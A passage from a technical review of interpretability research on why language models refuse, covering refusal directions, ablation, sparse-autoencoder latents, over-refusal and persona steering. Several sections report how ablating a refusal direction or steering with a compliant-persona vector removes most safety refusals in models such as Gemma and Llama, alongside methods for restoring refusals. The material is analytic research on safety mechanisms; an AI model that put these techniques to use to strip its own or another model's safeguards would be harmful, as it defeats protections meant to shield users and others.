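The directions had similar effects on whether Gemma refused, but they led to different reasons for refusing. When the test prompt was how to steal money from an old lady, steering with the human-life direction produced a reply that Gemma was not a person and could not act in the real world, while steering with the general safety direction produced a reply that the theft was illegal and immoral.

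Joad and colleagues measured this on 25 harmful prompts per direction, all of which the unaltered model refused. A language model sorted the replies by stated reason. The table shows the most common category and its share.

| Source of the direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions assuming a human life | inability, 100% | safety, 48% | safety, 64% |
| Incomplete requests | unclear request, 76% | unclear request, 60% | no refusal, 60% |
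| Indeterminate requests | inability, 92% | safety, 48% | inability, 80% |
| Unsupported tasks | inability, 100% | unclear request, 40% | inability, 84% |
| Seven safety-related sources | safety, 56–100% | safety, 68–92% | safety, 96–100% |

The bottom row is weak evidence because safety is the obvious reason to refuse a harmful request. The other rows are stronger evidence because the direction had to displace safety as the reason. It did so almost completely in Gemma, often in Qwen and only partly in Llama.

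In a further experiment that held the topic fixed, Joad and colleagues rewrote safety prompts to invite refusals based on inability, then rebuilt the direction. This raised the number of Gemma's replies that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting non-safety prompts as harmful ones had a smaller effect, raising the number that cited safety from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two other rewritings of safety prompts had no measurable effect. The direction evidently carries some information about the reason for refusing, but an overtly harmful prompt can outweigh it.

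### What remains after ablation

Ablation separates the kinds of refusal more sharply than steering does. Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction from Gemma and tested it on 47 prompts of each kind, all of which it had originally refused. Gemma then refused none of the prompts about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in each of the four kinds unrelated to safety.

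Llama and Qwen still refused 28% to 49% of requests of most of these four kinds, but only 11% and 15% of incomplete requests. Those two figures are hard to interpret because the prompts were chosen because Gemma refused them, and the other models may not have refused them all to begin with. The difference between safety requests and the other kinds is also not always clear, since Llama still refused 43% of one set of safety requests.

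Some refusals may survive removal of the refusal direction because the model can't do what was asked. A text model with no access to a recording can't transcribe it, so it can only decline or make something up. Continued refusal in such cases suggests that the model still represents what it can't do, but it doesn't require a second general-purpose refusal mechanism.

The effects of removing the 11 directions vary much more than the effects of adding them. In Gemma, removing the crime direction eliminated 14% of refusals across a pool of all kinds, while removing any one of the other ten eliminated 4% or less. Adding any of the 11 could make the same model refuse almost everything.

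Joad and colleagues argue for a shared component because a direction mixed from all 11 kinds of refusal removed 70% to 87% of refusals. However, according to their appendix, those figures come from whichever of several recipes worked best on each model. Evenly mixed directions removed 27% to 46% on average, depending on the model and the number of prompts. That is still more than most single-kind directions removed, which is evidence of a shared component, but weaker evidence than the 70% to 87% figures suggest.

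### Not knowing and not being willing

If the prompts for two kinds of refusal differ in wording and format, the directions computed from them will differ too, even if the model refuses both in the same way. To control for this, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote prompts in matched sets of four. In one set, two prompts ask for the phone number of a character in a novel, which the model can't know, and of a named neighbour, which it shouldn't give out. The two controls ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. The study tested three chat models and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. All six refused and answered as intended on all 213 sets, which cover 20 categories.

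Son and colleagues computed one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals, each by subtracting the matched controls. The two directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Joad and colleagues' general safety direction had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with their four non-safety directions. The studies used different layers and differ in many other ways, but the gap suggests that part of the apparent difference between kinds of refusal comes from unmatched prompts.

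To separate what the two directions share from what is specific to each, Son and colleagues took the direction halfway between them as the common one. Each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto it, which left a specific part of length 0.32 to 0.39. These numbers sound like further evidence of a dominant common component, but they follow from the cosine c alone:

common part = √((1 + c)/2)

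specific part = √((1 − c)/2)

The formulas give 0.92 and 0.39 for c = 0.70, and 0.95 and 0.32 for c = 0.79. Even two perpendicular directions would have a common part of 0.71.

Probes provide separate evidence of overlap. A probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was 81% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models and in a second dataset. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more heavily on the common component. The knowledge probe may instead have learned to detect made-up names, which would also explain why it was about 95% accurate on knowledge refusals but did poorly on safety refusals.

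The specific parts become prominent late in the network. Son and colleagues projected both refusal shifts onto the knowledge-specific part from the final layer. Both projections stayed near zero through most of the model, then the knowledge shift's projection became positive and the safety shift's became negative. The construction guarantees opposite signs at the final layer, because the two specific parts always point in exactly opposite directions. The late timing is more informative, and it persisted when they took the reference from other layers, though some of it may still come from the general growth of activations with depth.

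The effect of these late directions on the model's word scores is better evidence of their meaning. When the common direction is fed straight to the output stage, it raises the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowers those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the knowledge and safety directions has words such as "based" and "presently" at one end, and "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" at the other.

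Adding either direction made the models refuse more of the control prompts. The effect was large in the retrained Llama and small in the retrained Gemma. The paper prints one matched pair in which adding the knowledge-specific part led the model to attribute its refusal to a lack of information, and adding the safety-specific part led it to cite safety. With topic and format matched, the study is the most direct evidence so far that activations represent the reason for a refusal as well as the refusal itself. A single pair doesn't show how often steering changes the stated reason, but Joad and colleagues' counts suggest that this is common, at least in Gemma.

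Son and colleagues call the process "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later fills in the grounds. The model does seem to put the grounds into words in the late layers. But information about the grounds must already be present in some form when the model commits, because refusal depends on detecting some sign that a person is fictional or a request is harmful.

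Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap among refusals of ambiguous questions, questions about invented entities, and harmful requests. They worked mainly with the small model Qwen3-4B and also used matched pairs. Steering in the middle layers could raise or lower refusal, and a direction from one kind of refusal also affected the others, while random vectors had no effect. Directions from matched pairs had larger effects than those from pairs drawn from unrelated datasets, perhaps because they reflected fewer irrelevant differences.

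### How one effect can have many directions

A simplified model shows how these findings fit together. Suppose that the later layers produce a refusal whenever the projection onto some direction w is high enough. Suppose also that k leads to wording about missing knowledge and s to wording about safety, and that w, k and s are perpendicular to one another and have length one. An experimenter might then find these two refusal directions:

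r₁ = 0.8w + 0.6k

r₂ = 0.8w + 0.6s

The two directions have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they are clearly different. But adding α times either one raises the projection onto w by 0.8α, so both have the same effect on whether the model refuses. Their other components differ, and these affect the reason the model gives. Any direction with a positive component along w will work if α is large enough. A smaller component requires a larger α, which would explain why Joad and colleagues' non-safety directions took effect more slowly.

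Ablation follows a different rule. Take an activation that projects onto w with strength p and has no component along s. Removing r₂ leaves

p × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.36p

If the direction had a component of only 0.4 along w, ablating it would leave p × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.84p, most of the original signal. Steering can make up for a poorly aligned direction with a larger α, but ablation has no equivalent adjustment. This is why a direction can be very good at inducing refusals but almost useless for removing them, as 10 of the 11 were in Gemma.

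Refusal can fairly be called "a single direction" in terms of the effect on whether the model refuses, but the vectors that produce this effect point in many directions and come with different reasons for refusing. Joad and colleagues trace what these vectors have in common to a core of sparse features shared by all 11 kinds of refusal, which the next section covers.

Real models don't fit this picture exactly. In Gemma, two directions from the WildGuardMix dataset removed 2% and 76% of refusals, although random samples from that dataset usually give nearly identical directions. The cone and steering-dimensionality results also suggest that w may not be a single line, and for instructed refusals it almost certainly isn't.

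### Whether fewer refusals mean better answers

A model that rarely refuses may still give poor replies. This matters especially when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, because a refusal can leave someone in distress without a response and a careless answer can do harm. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how eight models reply to such disclosures, using three sets of social media posts. The posts mostly express distress rather than ask for help with self-harm.

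For their experiments on model internals, Goel and colleagues built a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. It still predicted which disclosures of distress a model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. The models may therefore refuse people in distress through the same internal mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests. As Goel and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish that the models mistake disclosures of distress for harmful requests.

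They then ablated the direction. The tests used every disclosure the model had refused and, where available, an equal number it had answered. Refusals here include replies that only refer the user elsewhere or otherwise fail to engage. A second language model checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as inattention to the disclosure, inaccurate information and uncritical agreement. The last two columns give the percentage of replies with at least one fault.

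| Model and posts | Refused, unaltered | Refused, ablated | Faulty, unaltered | Faulty, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Reddit | 35% | 19% | 45% | 71% |
| Phi-4-mini, SH-Detection | 37% | 14% | 35% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini, X-Sensitive | 40% | 10% | 27% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Reddit | 34% | 0% | 48% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SH-Detection | 30% | 1% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, X-Sensitive | 39% | 0% | 22% | 22% |

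Refusals fell in all six comparisons, and faults rose in five. The altered models also mentioned suicide or self-harm risk less often. On the Reddit posts, the share of Llama's responses that mentioned it fell from 74% to 53%. Ablating a random direction had little effect on faults there, so the damage came from ablating this particular direction, not from ablation in general.

Some of the rise may occur because a reply that engages with the user contains more text, and so more to find fault with. But the models also produced engaged replies with few faults when Goel and colleagues gave them a protocol, written with clinicians, for acknowledging the disclosure, asking about immediate safety and helping the person reach support. On its own, the protocol significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and it also lowered refusal in the models that refused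 most. By contrast, merely labelling the Reddit posts as suicidal lowered Llama's refusal rate from 13% to 1% but raised its error rate from 56% to 72%.

A language model assigned all of these scores using a checklist, so they don't measure whether a reply would have helped the person who wrote the post. They do show that refusal and answer quality can change independently. Ablation removes the refusal, but it doesn't ensure that the reply the model writes instead is good.

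### From interventions to ordinary prompts

Steering may create activations unlike any that ordinary prompts produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under practical assumptions that almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered internal state exactly. They warn against taking successful steering as evidence about what prompts can do. However, an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence, because prompts are made of discrete tokens while steering can shift activations by any amount. The theorem doesn't establish how close a prompt could come, and a steered state very near a natural one might still be informative.

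Popular steering methods also do not faithfully reproduce the changes in activations that an instruction in the prompt causes, according to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). Most methods apply the same strength at every token. Varying the strength from token to token brought steering closer to the effect of a prompt and made it work better. A uniform push along a refusal direction can therefore cause refusals without resembling what happens when a model refuses by itself.

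Ablating a direction avoids the problem of adding an arbitrary amount of it. But changing activations along the direction by amounts that occur naturally would better test whether natural differences along it determine which requests a model refuses.

Goel and colleagues come close to such a test. They measured g, the average amount by which the clinicians' protocol lowered the projection onto the refusal direction. They then subtracted g when the protocol was absent and added it back when the protocol was present. In Phi-4-mini, on the Reddit posts, subtracting g cut refusals from 35% to 15%, and adding it back raised them from 2% to 11%. Random shifts of the same size did not produce this pattern. In that model, a shift no larger than one caused by a real prompt is enough to change the refusal rate. Adding g back barely affected quality, with faults in only 4% of replies, so the protocol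 must improve the answers mainly in some other way.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, subtracting g reduced refusals only about as much as random shifts of the same size did, and adding g back under the protocol did not restore them. Yet ablating the whole direction had eliminated almost every refusal in this model.

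## Sparse features behind refusals and harmful answers

A difference in means combines everything that differs between two sets of prompts. A refusal direction computed this way might therefore mix a signal about fraud, another about illegality in general and a third that produces an apology. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split activations into features that they can inspect and change one at a time. They can then study what different refusals have in common, and whether a harmful answer has features of its own or merely lacks those of a refusal.

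### From one activation to a few latents

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for chat models of the Qwen3 family. Their encoder multiplies the activation x by a learned matrix and adds a constant, which gives one number for each latent in the dictionary:

z = W_enc x + b_enc

The SAE then sets most of these numbers to zero. Each latent j has its own threshold θ_j, and its activation is

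f_j = z_j if z_j > θ_j, and 0 otherwise

A latent "fires" when f_j is above zero. Each latent also has a fixed direction d_j in the residual stream, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the latents that fired:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Suppose that a dictionary has only three latents, that z comes out as 7.0, 0.4 and 3.1, and that every threshold is 1. The first and third latents fire, and x̂ = 7.0d₁ + 3.1d₃ + b_dec. Real dictionaries are far larger. The one that Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applies to Qwen3-1.7B describes each activation of 2,048 numbers with 50 latents out of 32,768. (It keeps the 50 largest values instead of using thresholds.)

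Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises each latent that fires:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents that fire)

This loss has no term for refusal, so researchers work out afterwards what a latent responds to, usually by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking a language model to describe them. They can also steer with a latent by adding its direction to the model's activations, or ablate it by setting f_j to zero before decoding.

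### Choosing the latents that go with refusal

To find the few latents that matter for refusal, Joad and colleagues record which ones fire at the token just before the reply. Each latent gets a firing-rate score:

score = (share of harmful-refused prompts on which it fires) − (share of benign-complied prompts on which it fires)

A latent that fires on 28 of 32 harmful-refused prompts and 4 of 32 benign-complied ones scores 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. One that fires on every prompt scores 0, even if it fires much more strongly on the harmful ones, because activation strength doesn't affect the score.

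Like the usual contrast for refusal directions, this score mixes harm with refusal. In the invented table below, one latent responds only to harm and the other only to a coming refusal:

| Share of prompts on which it fires | Harmful-refused | Harmful-complied | Benign-refused | Benign-complied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm latent** | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.8 |
| **Refusal latent** | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |

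The two middle columns distinguish harm latents from refusal latents, but the score doesn't use them. Joad and colleagues exclude those groups to keep out cases in which the model misbehaves. Directions from this contrast mostly tracked harm, even when read at the end of the template, which should somewhat favour refusal. Many of the top-scoring latents probably track harm too. Harm and refusal do seem separable in principle, since Yeo and colleagues found separate sets of features for each.

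He et al. choose their latent from the reply instead. They take one harmful request followed by a refusal and look for latents that fire often and strongly on the refusal's words. A latent chosen this way is more closely tied to the act of declining, but with only one example, it could just as well respond to apologies.

### A shared core and a long tail

Joad and colleagues scored latents in Gemma-2-9B and a Llama 3 model separately for each of their 11 kinds of refusal. For each kind, they averaged the directions of the ten top-scoring latents and added the average to the model's activations while it wrote its reply. They chose ten after trying every number up to 15, because fewer gave unstable results and more introduced noise.

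At the strongest setting, Gemma refused 71% to 100% of harmful prompts and 65% to 100% of benign ones, depending on the kind of refusal that supplied the latents. Random sets of latents had much weaker effects, which didn't grow steadily with steering strength. So steering with ten latents has roughly the same effect as steering with a whole refusal direction, and is no more selective for harmful requests. Llama sometimes refused benign prompts more often than harmful ones. With the latents for crime requests, it refused 98% of benign prompts and only 59% of harmful ones.

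A single latent can have a similar effect. When He and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with a chosen latent, refusals of XSTest's unsafe questions rose from 69% to 95%, and refusals of its safe questions rose from 3% to 52%. The same procedure produced smaller increases in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, from 60% to 76% on unsafe questions and from 4% to 10% on safe ones. The comparison with a random latent is hard to interpret because steering with it cut Qwen3-4B's refusals of unsafe questions to 2%, which suggests that steering at that strength garbled the replies.

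Joad and colleagues argue that their 11 directions have similar effects because they are different mixtures of largely the same latents. When they rebuilt each direction from its top-ranked latents, the result had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original. They describe a core of latents that recur in all 11 kinds of refusal and a tail of latents that each appear in only one or a few. Tail latents are associated with a style, such as a curt "I don't understand", or with a domain, such as legal disclaimers in replies to requests for professional advice.

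The reported size of the core, the set of latents shared by all kinds of refusal, is doubtful. The paper lists the 1,000 top-scoring latents out of 16,384 for each of 11 kinds of refusal, and reports that between 878 and 893 latents appear in all 11 lists in each of three layers. Yet its tables include pairs of lists that share only 787, 767 and 731 latents in those layers. Any latent in all 11 lists is also in every pair, so the core can't be larger than the smallest pairwise overlap.

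Even the smaller numbers may overstate the size of the core. Only a limited number of latents fire on any one prompt, and the experiment reads every prompt at the same template token, so a list of 1,000 could include many latents with scores at or near zero. Such lists would overlap regardless of what the refusals had in common. Ten of the 11 lists also use the same pool of benign prompts, which could add to the overlap. A core seems likely to exist, given how similarly the directions behave, but the overlap counts are poor evidence of its size.

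GPT-4 labelled each latent after seeing the 20 prompts that most strongly activated that latent. Latents that recurred across the datasets got labels such as "Harmful content requests", "Prohibited/illicit content" and "Impossible knowledge requests". The specialised latents included ones for harassment, criminal how-to questions, exact predictions of the future and audio transcription.

All of these labels describe requests rather than refusals. The latents could be detecting reasons to refuse, but the pattern could also be an artefact, because GPT-4 was given only prompts and had no refusals to describe.

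Some labels changed with the dataset. Latent 7137 was labelled as missing or external content in the pooled data, as malware and doxxing among crime requests, and as transcribing attached media among unsupported tasks. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that such latents have several meanings that depend on context. Their data can't exclude the simpler possibility that the latent fires whenever the model is about to refuse. It would then fire most on whatever the model refuses in each dataset, and a labeller who saw only those prompts would give it a different label each time.

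### Concepts that lead to a refusal

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Daniel and Andy looked for features that come earlier in the process than the latents at the end of the template. They studied the chat version of Gemma-2-2b, which has a refusal direction at layer 15, and tried to find which concepts at layer 5, on the tokens of the request itself, push a prompt towards that direction.

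Their tool is the gradient. Let R be the projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15, at the last token of the template. The gradient g_t says how R would respond to a small change in the layer-5 activation at token t. If someone added a small amount ε of a latent's direction d_j at that token, R would change by about ε(g_t·d_j). Adding these products over all the tokens of the prompt gives each latent a score:

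score_j = Σ_t g_t·d_j

A latent scores high if making it more active would raise R. It can score high even when it is inactive on the prompt, so the method can find interpretations of the request that the model is not using.

Daniel and Andy wrote three harmless prompts meant to lie near the border between refusal and compliance. They asked how to hug a person, how to test a new bacterium in a laboratory, and how to get a client to pay for a service. Gemma answered all three. The researchers then added one high-scoring latent at a time, usually at about its maximum natural strength. They added it only to the prompt's tokens, so that it would change how the model processed the request without directly steering the reply.

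| Request | Latent added at layer 5 | What the refusal cited |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging a person | sexual content | sexually explicit content |
| Testing a new bacterium | infectious disease | a "potentially dangerous pathogen" |
| Getting a client to pay | scam | the harm and illegality of scams |

Adding the refusal direction to the payment request also made Gemma refuse, but the reply went on to describe asking for money in exchange for a service as legitimate. So the concept latents add a particular suspicion to the reply, whereas the refusal direction produces a refusal without supplying a reason for it. At the other end of the ranking, the latents that would lower R for the hugging request were about social gestures, farewells and greetings, which are innocent contexts for a hug.

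A commenter objected that a model may make up its justification after it has decided to refuse. The objection is weaker here than usual because the researchers had inserted the concept themselves and knew what had changed. The gradient and the projection R also provide evidence independent of the text, and the top latents raised R more than randomly chosen ones did.

The experiment can't show how often this happens on ordinary prompts. Adding a strong "scam" latent to a payment request makes it look much like a request about scams to the later layers, so it's no surprise that the model refuses. Daniel and Andy chose layer 5 arbitrarily and tested only three prompts, all picked because the model's responses would be easy to change. They did find a plausible way an over-refusal could begin, where the early layers represent an innocent request as sinister and the later layers respond as they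 normally would.

### The latent that writes the first word

At the opposite end of the network, Kazei studied how a refusal begins. These refusals come from missing knowledge and are unrelated to safety. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and refused 147. Nearly all the refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

In the last layer, latent 2191 raises the scores of various spellings of "as" and its Chinese equivalent. It fired on all the refusals and on 49% of the wrong answers. Kazei added its direction once, at the last token of the prompt, for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the addition was large enough, a refusal opener became the most likely first word for all 30.

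Only about a third of the replies with a forced opening turned into refusals. The others began with something like "As of 2024" and went on to answer. Starting the reply with the same opening words, without changing the activations, produced refusals at about the same rate. Latent 2191 seems to control how the reply starts, and the rest seems to follow from the words already written. Measuring refusal only by the probability of the first token would have suggested that this latent controls the whole decision.

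Latent 14034 is associated with words of apology such as "Sorry". It fired on 97% of the refusals, but none of them contained an apology, and adding its direction produced no apologies either, even at strengths that were ample for latent 2191. A latent can therefore separate refusals from answers very well without visibly affecting their wording, so firing rates need a causal check.

Kazei searched the same 32,768 latents for one that marked wrong answers as clearly as latent 2191 marks refusals, and found nothing comparable. The latents that fired more on wrong answers were related to topic, phrasing and the formatting of an attempted answer. Kazei's explanation is that this model answers by default, even when it lacks the fact, so no special state accompanies a wrong answer. Other models may decline by default. Kazei cites work on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for familiar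 names suppress that default.

Whether a request is harmful can usually be read from a model's activations, even when the model answers. The activations may not show whether an answer is wrong, because that depends on facts the model may not have. This difference is a reason not to assume that harmful answers, like wrong ones, are just what a model produces when nothing makes it refuse.

### Do harmful answers have features of their own?

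The most direct evidence comes from *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, August 2026), which presents a method for restoring refusals. They built GUISE, a set of 900 harmful requests in plausible settings such as fiction or professional work. On a held-out third of these, the unaltered Qwen3.5-4B-Base gave a harmful reply 90% of the time. That figure is high partly because they had revised the requests until this same model answered more of them.

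They propose that a refusal needs two changes, one that weakens the harmful answer already under way and another that makes a refusal available in its place. They look for the latents behind each change separately.

To find the latents that support a harmful answer, the researchers let the model begin its reply and take up to the first 32 tokens. They keep the content words, preferring those that also occur in the request. They then estimate how much each latent contributed to the probability of those words by multiplying its activation by the gradient, and set the 12 strongest contributors to zero for the whole reply. They repeat this selection for each request.

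The refusal latents stay the same for all requests. Ding and colleagues ran the model on 16 written examples of refusals and averaged each latent's activation over the words of the answer. From this they subtracted its average on ordinary answers or on harmful ones, whichever was higher:

refusal margin = refusal average − max(ordinary average, harmful average)

A latent with averages of 5, 1 and 2 would have a margin of 3 (5 − 2). The subtraction removes latents that are active in every kind of answer. In the 4B model, only two refusal latents were kept, and these were added at the first eight positions of the reply.

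| Model | | Harmful reply | Refusal | Other harmless reply | Unusable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | unaltered | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| | with REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | unaltered | 88.7% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| | with REINS | 24.8% | 43.9% | 18.6% | 12.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | unaltered | 82.0% | 3.0% | 14.7% | 0.3% |
| | with REINS | 51.7% | 21.3% | 19.0% | 8.0% |

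Setting random latents to zero left the 4B model's harmful replies at 90%. Two other language models also scored the 4B results and rated 25% and 20% of replies harmful, so the improvement doesn't depend on one judge. The effect was much smaller in Gemma-3-1B-IT, the only one of the three models with chat training. Base models have little trained refusal to restore, and their harmful answers may arise differently from those of chat models.

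Ding and colleagues tested adding refusal latents and removing the latents behind the harmful answer separately, and the results suggest that harmful answers have their own features. Adding only the refusal latents increased refusals, but many harmful answers remained. Removing only the latents behind the answer reduced harmful replies, but many of the new replies were harmless without being refusals. If a harmful answer were only the absence of a refusal signal, adding that signal should have been enough to prevent it, and removing other latents should have had no effect of its own.

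They also report that the two sets of latents hardly overlap. In the 4B model, none of 7,200 selections of a harmful-answer latent was also a refusal latent, and in the 2B model only three were. This result is weaker than it seems, because the ranking discourages overlap. It multiplies a latent's harmful-answer score by 0.15 if it tends to fire in refusals or safety talk, and it marks down refusal candidates that fire on harmful instructions. Overlap was also unlikely from the start because there were only two refusal latents in a collection of about 655,000 (32 layers of 20,480 each).

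Something other than refusal sustains harmful answers, and Ding and colleagues interpret it as general support for unsafe help that isn't tied to one topic. Of the 25 latents that the method selected most often in the 4B model, 23 fire on harmful, manipulative or private material. For a request about money laundering, the method selected latents for sourcing drugs and looking up private addresses. However, those 25 latents account for only 38% of all selections (16% in the 2B model), and the ranking had already penalised latents related to safety and formatting, which made harmful ones more likely to be selected.

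The results also fit a more modest interpretation, in which some of the removed latents may simply carry the subject matter that any detailed answer needs. The method finds whichever latents support the words of the current reply, so on an innocent request it would find those behind an innocent answer. REINS does interfere with innocent answers. On the safe requests that GUISE pairs with the harmful ones, normal replies fell from 88% to 67% and refusals rose from 4% to 22%. Ding and colleagues avoid most of this with a gate that first checks whether the prompt looks harmful. The paired requests could be used to test this interpretation. If the method chose much the same latents for the safe request as for the harmful one, those latents would represent the topic rather than the harm.

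REINS is good evidence that harmful answers depend on active features, and not only on the absence of a refusal. It's much weaker evidence for a general feature of harmful fulfilment. The method has to choose new latents for every request, so it has not found such a feature.

### How far to trust a dictionary

All of these results depend on the dictionary, and dictionaries vary widely. Ding and colleagues' SAEs for the 4B model reproduce about 89% of the variation in the activations. The one Kazei uses reproduces about half, perhaps partly because its makers trained it on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and Kazei applied it to the chat version. With half the variation missing, the failure to find a latent for wrong answers is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent them, and Kazei limits the claim to this one dictionary in one layer. The training text also matters. Ding and colleagues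 mixed in two safety datasets, while He and colleagues trained on educational web pages, where refusals must be rare.

A larger dictionary can also split one broad latent into several narrow ones, or let a narrow latent take over some of the cases that a broad one used to cover. He and colleagues suspect that this is why their dictionaries of 65,000 latents were less stable than those of 16,000 when trained on attention output. For refusal, the line between a shared core and a specialised tail may therefore depend on dictionary size. One general latent for prohibited content at 16,000 could become separate latents for drugs, weapons and fraud at 65,000, even though the model is the same.

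Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that some latents involved in refusal are inactive until others are removed, and then take over their role. A score based on firing rates can't find these latents, because they never fire on the sampled prompts. If removing a latent changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that it had no effect, because another latent may have replaced it.

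Telltale words can distort a latent's score, just as they can a probe's. A latent's label also doesn't always explain why the latent matters for refusal. Most of the latents that Prakash and colleagues traced to refusal had labels about programming or punctuation, and only some had labels about harm or violence. They suggest that the texts used to label the latents may have been a poor match, or that the latents carry general grammatical structure.

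The case for training dictionaries rests on the belief that single neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to several unrelated things. In late 2026 some interpretability researchers argued that neurons are easier to interpret than this belief assumes. If they are right, some of what SAEs find about refusal may be visible directly in the neurons, without reconstruction error or a choice of dictionary size. The other checks would still be needed, because a neuron that fires on refused prompts, like an SAE latent, could be responding to harm, to wording or to the coming refusal.

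## Experiments that change the persona or the written reasoning

Most of the experiments so far left the model in its default role as a helpful assistant, and most used models that answer at once. But users also ask models to play other characters, and reasoning models write out their reasoning before the visible answer, so the decision whether to refuse can form or change over hundreds of tokens. Researchers can change the persona or the reasoning alongside the refusal direction to find out what else refusal depends on.

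### A persona direction that suppresses refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote eight system instructions (text that sets the model's role before the conversation) asking the model to answer directly and completely, and eight asking it to evade and withhold. They computed a compliant-persona direction by subtracting the mean activation under the evasive instructions from the mean under the direct ones, at the last token before the reply.

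They added this direction while the models responded to 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97% to 2%, and Qwen's from 69% to 32%. But only 42% of the steered Llama's replies were harmful according to at least one of two classifiers. Another 56% were neither refusals nor harmful, and Zhong and Li describe these as mostly incoherent or off topic. Some may have been safe redirections, since 26% of the unaltered Qwen's replies fell into the same category, and an unaltered model seldom writes nonsense. Both steered models stayed coherent on 50 harmless questions.

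The persona direction has a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona can't work by cancelling the refusal direction, because that would need a cosine near −1, but the cosines alone don't rule this out. Adding a vector of length L along the persona direction lowers the refusal projection by 0.18L in Llama and 0.28L in Qwen. If L is large, that may be a substantial part of the normal gap in refusal projection between harmful and harmless requests. Zhong and Li don't report how the reduction compares with this gap.

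It is also doubtful how much of this direction reflects the persona. Several of the withholding instructions explicitly tell the model to refuse, so the direction partly reflects the difference between answering and refusing on instruction. A low cosine similarity with the safety refusal direction doesn't rule this out, because Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that instructed refusals, unlike safety refusals, don't reduce to one direction.

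### Why the effect appears late

Zhong and Li start from Daniel and Andy's three-stage account of refusal. Early and middle layers determine whether to refuse, middle layers encode the result along the refusal direction, and late layers use it to produce the words. To find the stage at which the persona interferes, Zhong and Li added the persona direction a little over 60% of the way through Llama's layers and about 70% of the way through Qwen's. They then tried to restore refusal with a second intervention at various depths.

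| Second intervention | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 32% |
| Remove persona direction two layers earlier | 2% | 28% |
| Remove it at the same layer | 97% | 67% |
| Remove it two layers later | 86% | 76% |
| Remove it four layers later | 50% | 38% |
| Remove a random direction two layers later | 2% | 32% |
| Add refusal direction six layers earlier | 3% | 23% |
| Add it two layers later | 43% | 70% |
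| Add it two and four layers later | 66% | 70% |

The best evidence comes from removing the added persona vector two layers later. This restored most of Llama's refusals and all of Qwen's, while removing a random direction had no effect. The information needed for a refusal must therefore have survived those two layers, with the persona acting mainly on the layers that followed. When the vector was removed after four layers, much of the loss of refusals remained.

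Two of the other rows are less informative than they look. If v is the persona direction, scaled to length one, then adding αv and removing the component along v at the same layer gives

x + αv − ((x + αv)·v)v = x − (x·v)v

The α term drops out, so the near-perfect recovery shows only that Llama can refuse without its natural component along v. Zhong and Li cite the failure of removal two layers earlier as evidence that the effect lies in a narrow band of late layers. But that removal had to fail because it came before the addition, and it would have failed at whatever layer they made the addition.

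Zhong and Li also cite the refusal direction as evidence, since it helped when they added it after the persona but not when they added it before. That would make sense if the persona blocked an earlier refusal signal. However, the early addition seems to have caused other problems. Llama Guard 3, one of the two classifiers, marked 98% of the resulting Llama replies as unsafe, yet a judge that looked for usable harmful detail found almost none. When they combined the early addition with the later removal of the persona, Llama refused only 32% of requests, compared with 86% for the removal alone. Zhong and Li acknowledge this problem and rely on the removals for their argument.

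The removals establish that a change in late layers can suppress a refusal that earlier layers have prepared. At the last token before the reply, a probe on any layer before the one where the persona is added would give exactly the same reading with and without the persona, although Llama's refusal rate differs by 95 points. The experimenters chose the depth, so these results don't show whether personas normally act this late. A persona that comes from the prompt is present from the first layer and could also affect whether the model recognises harm.

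### Personas that come from a prompt

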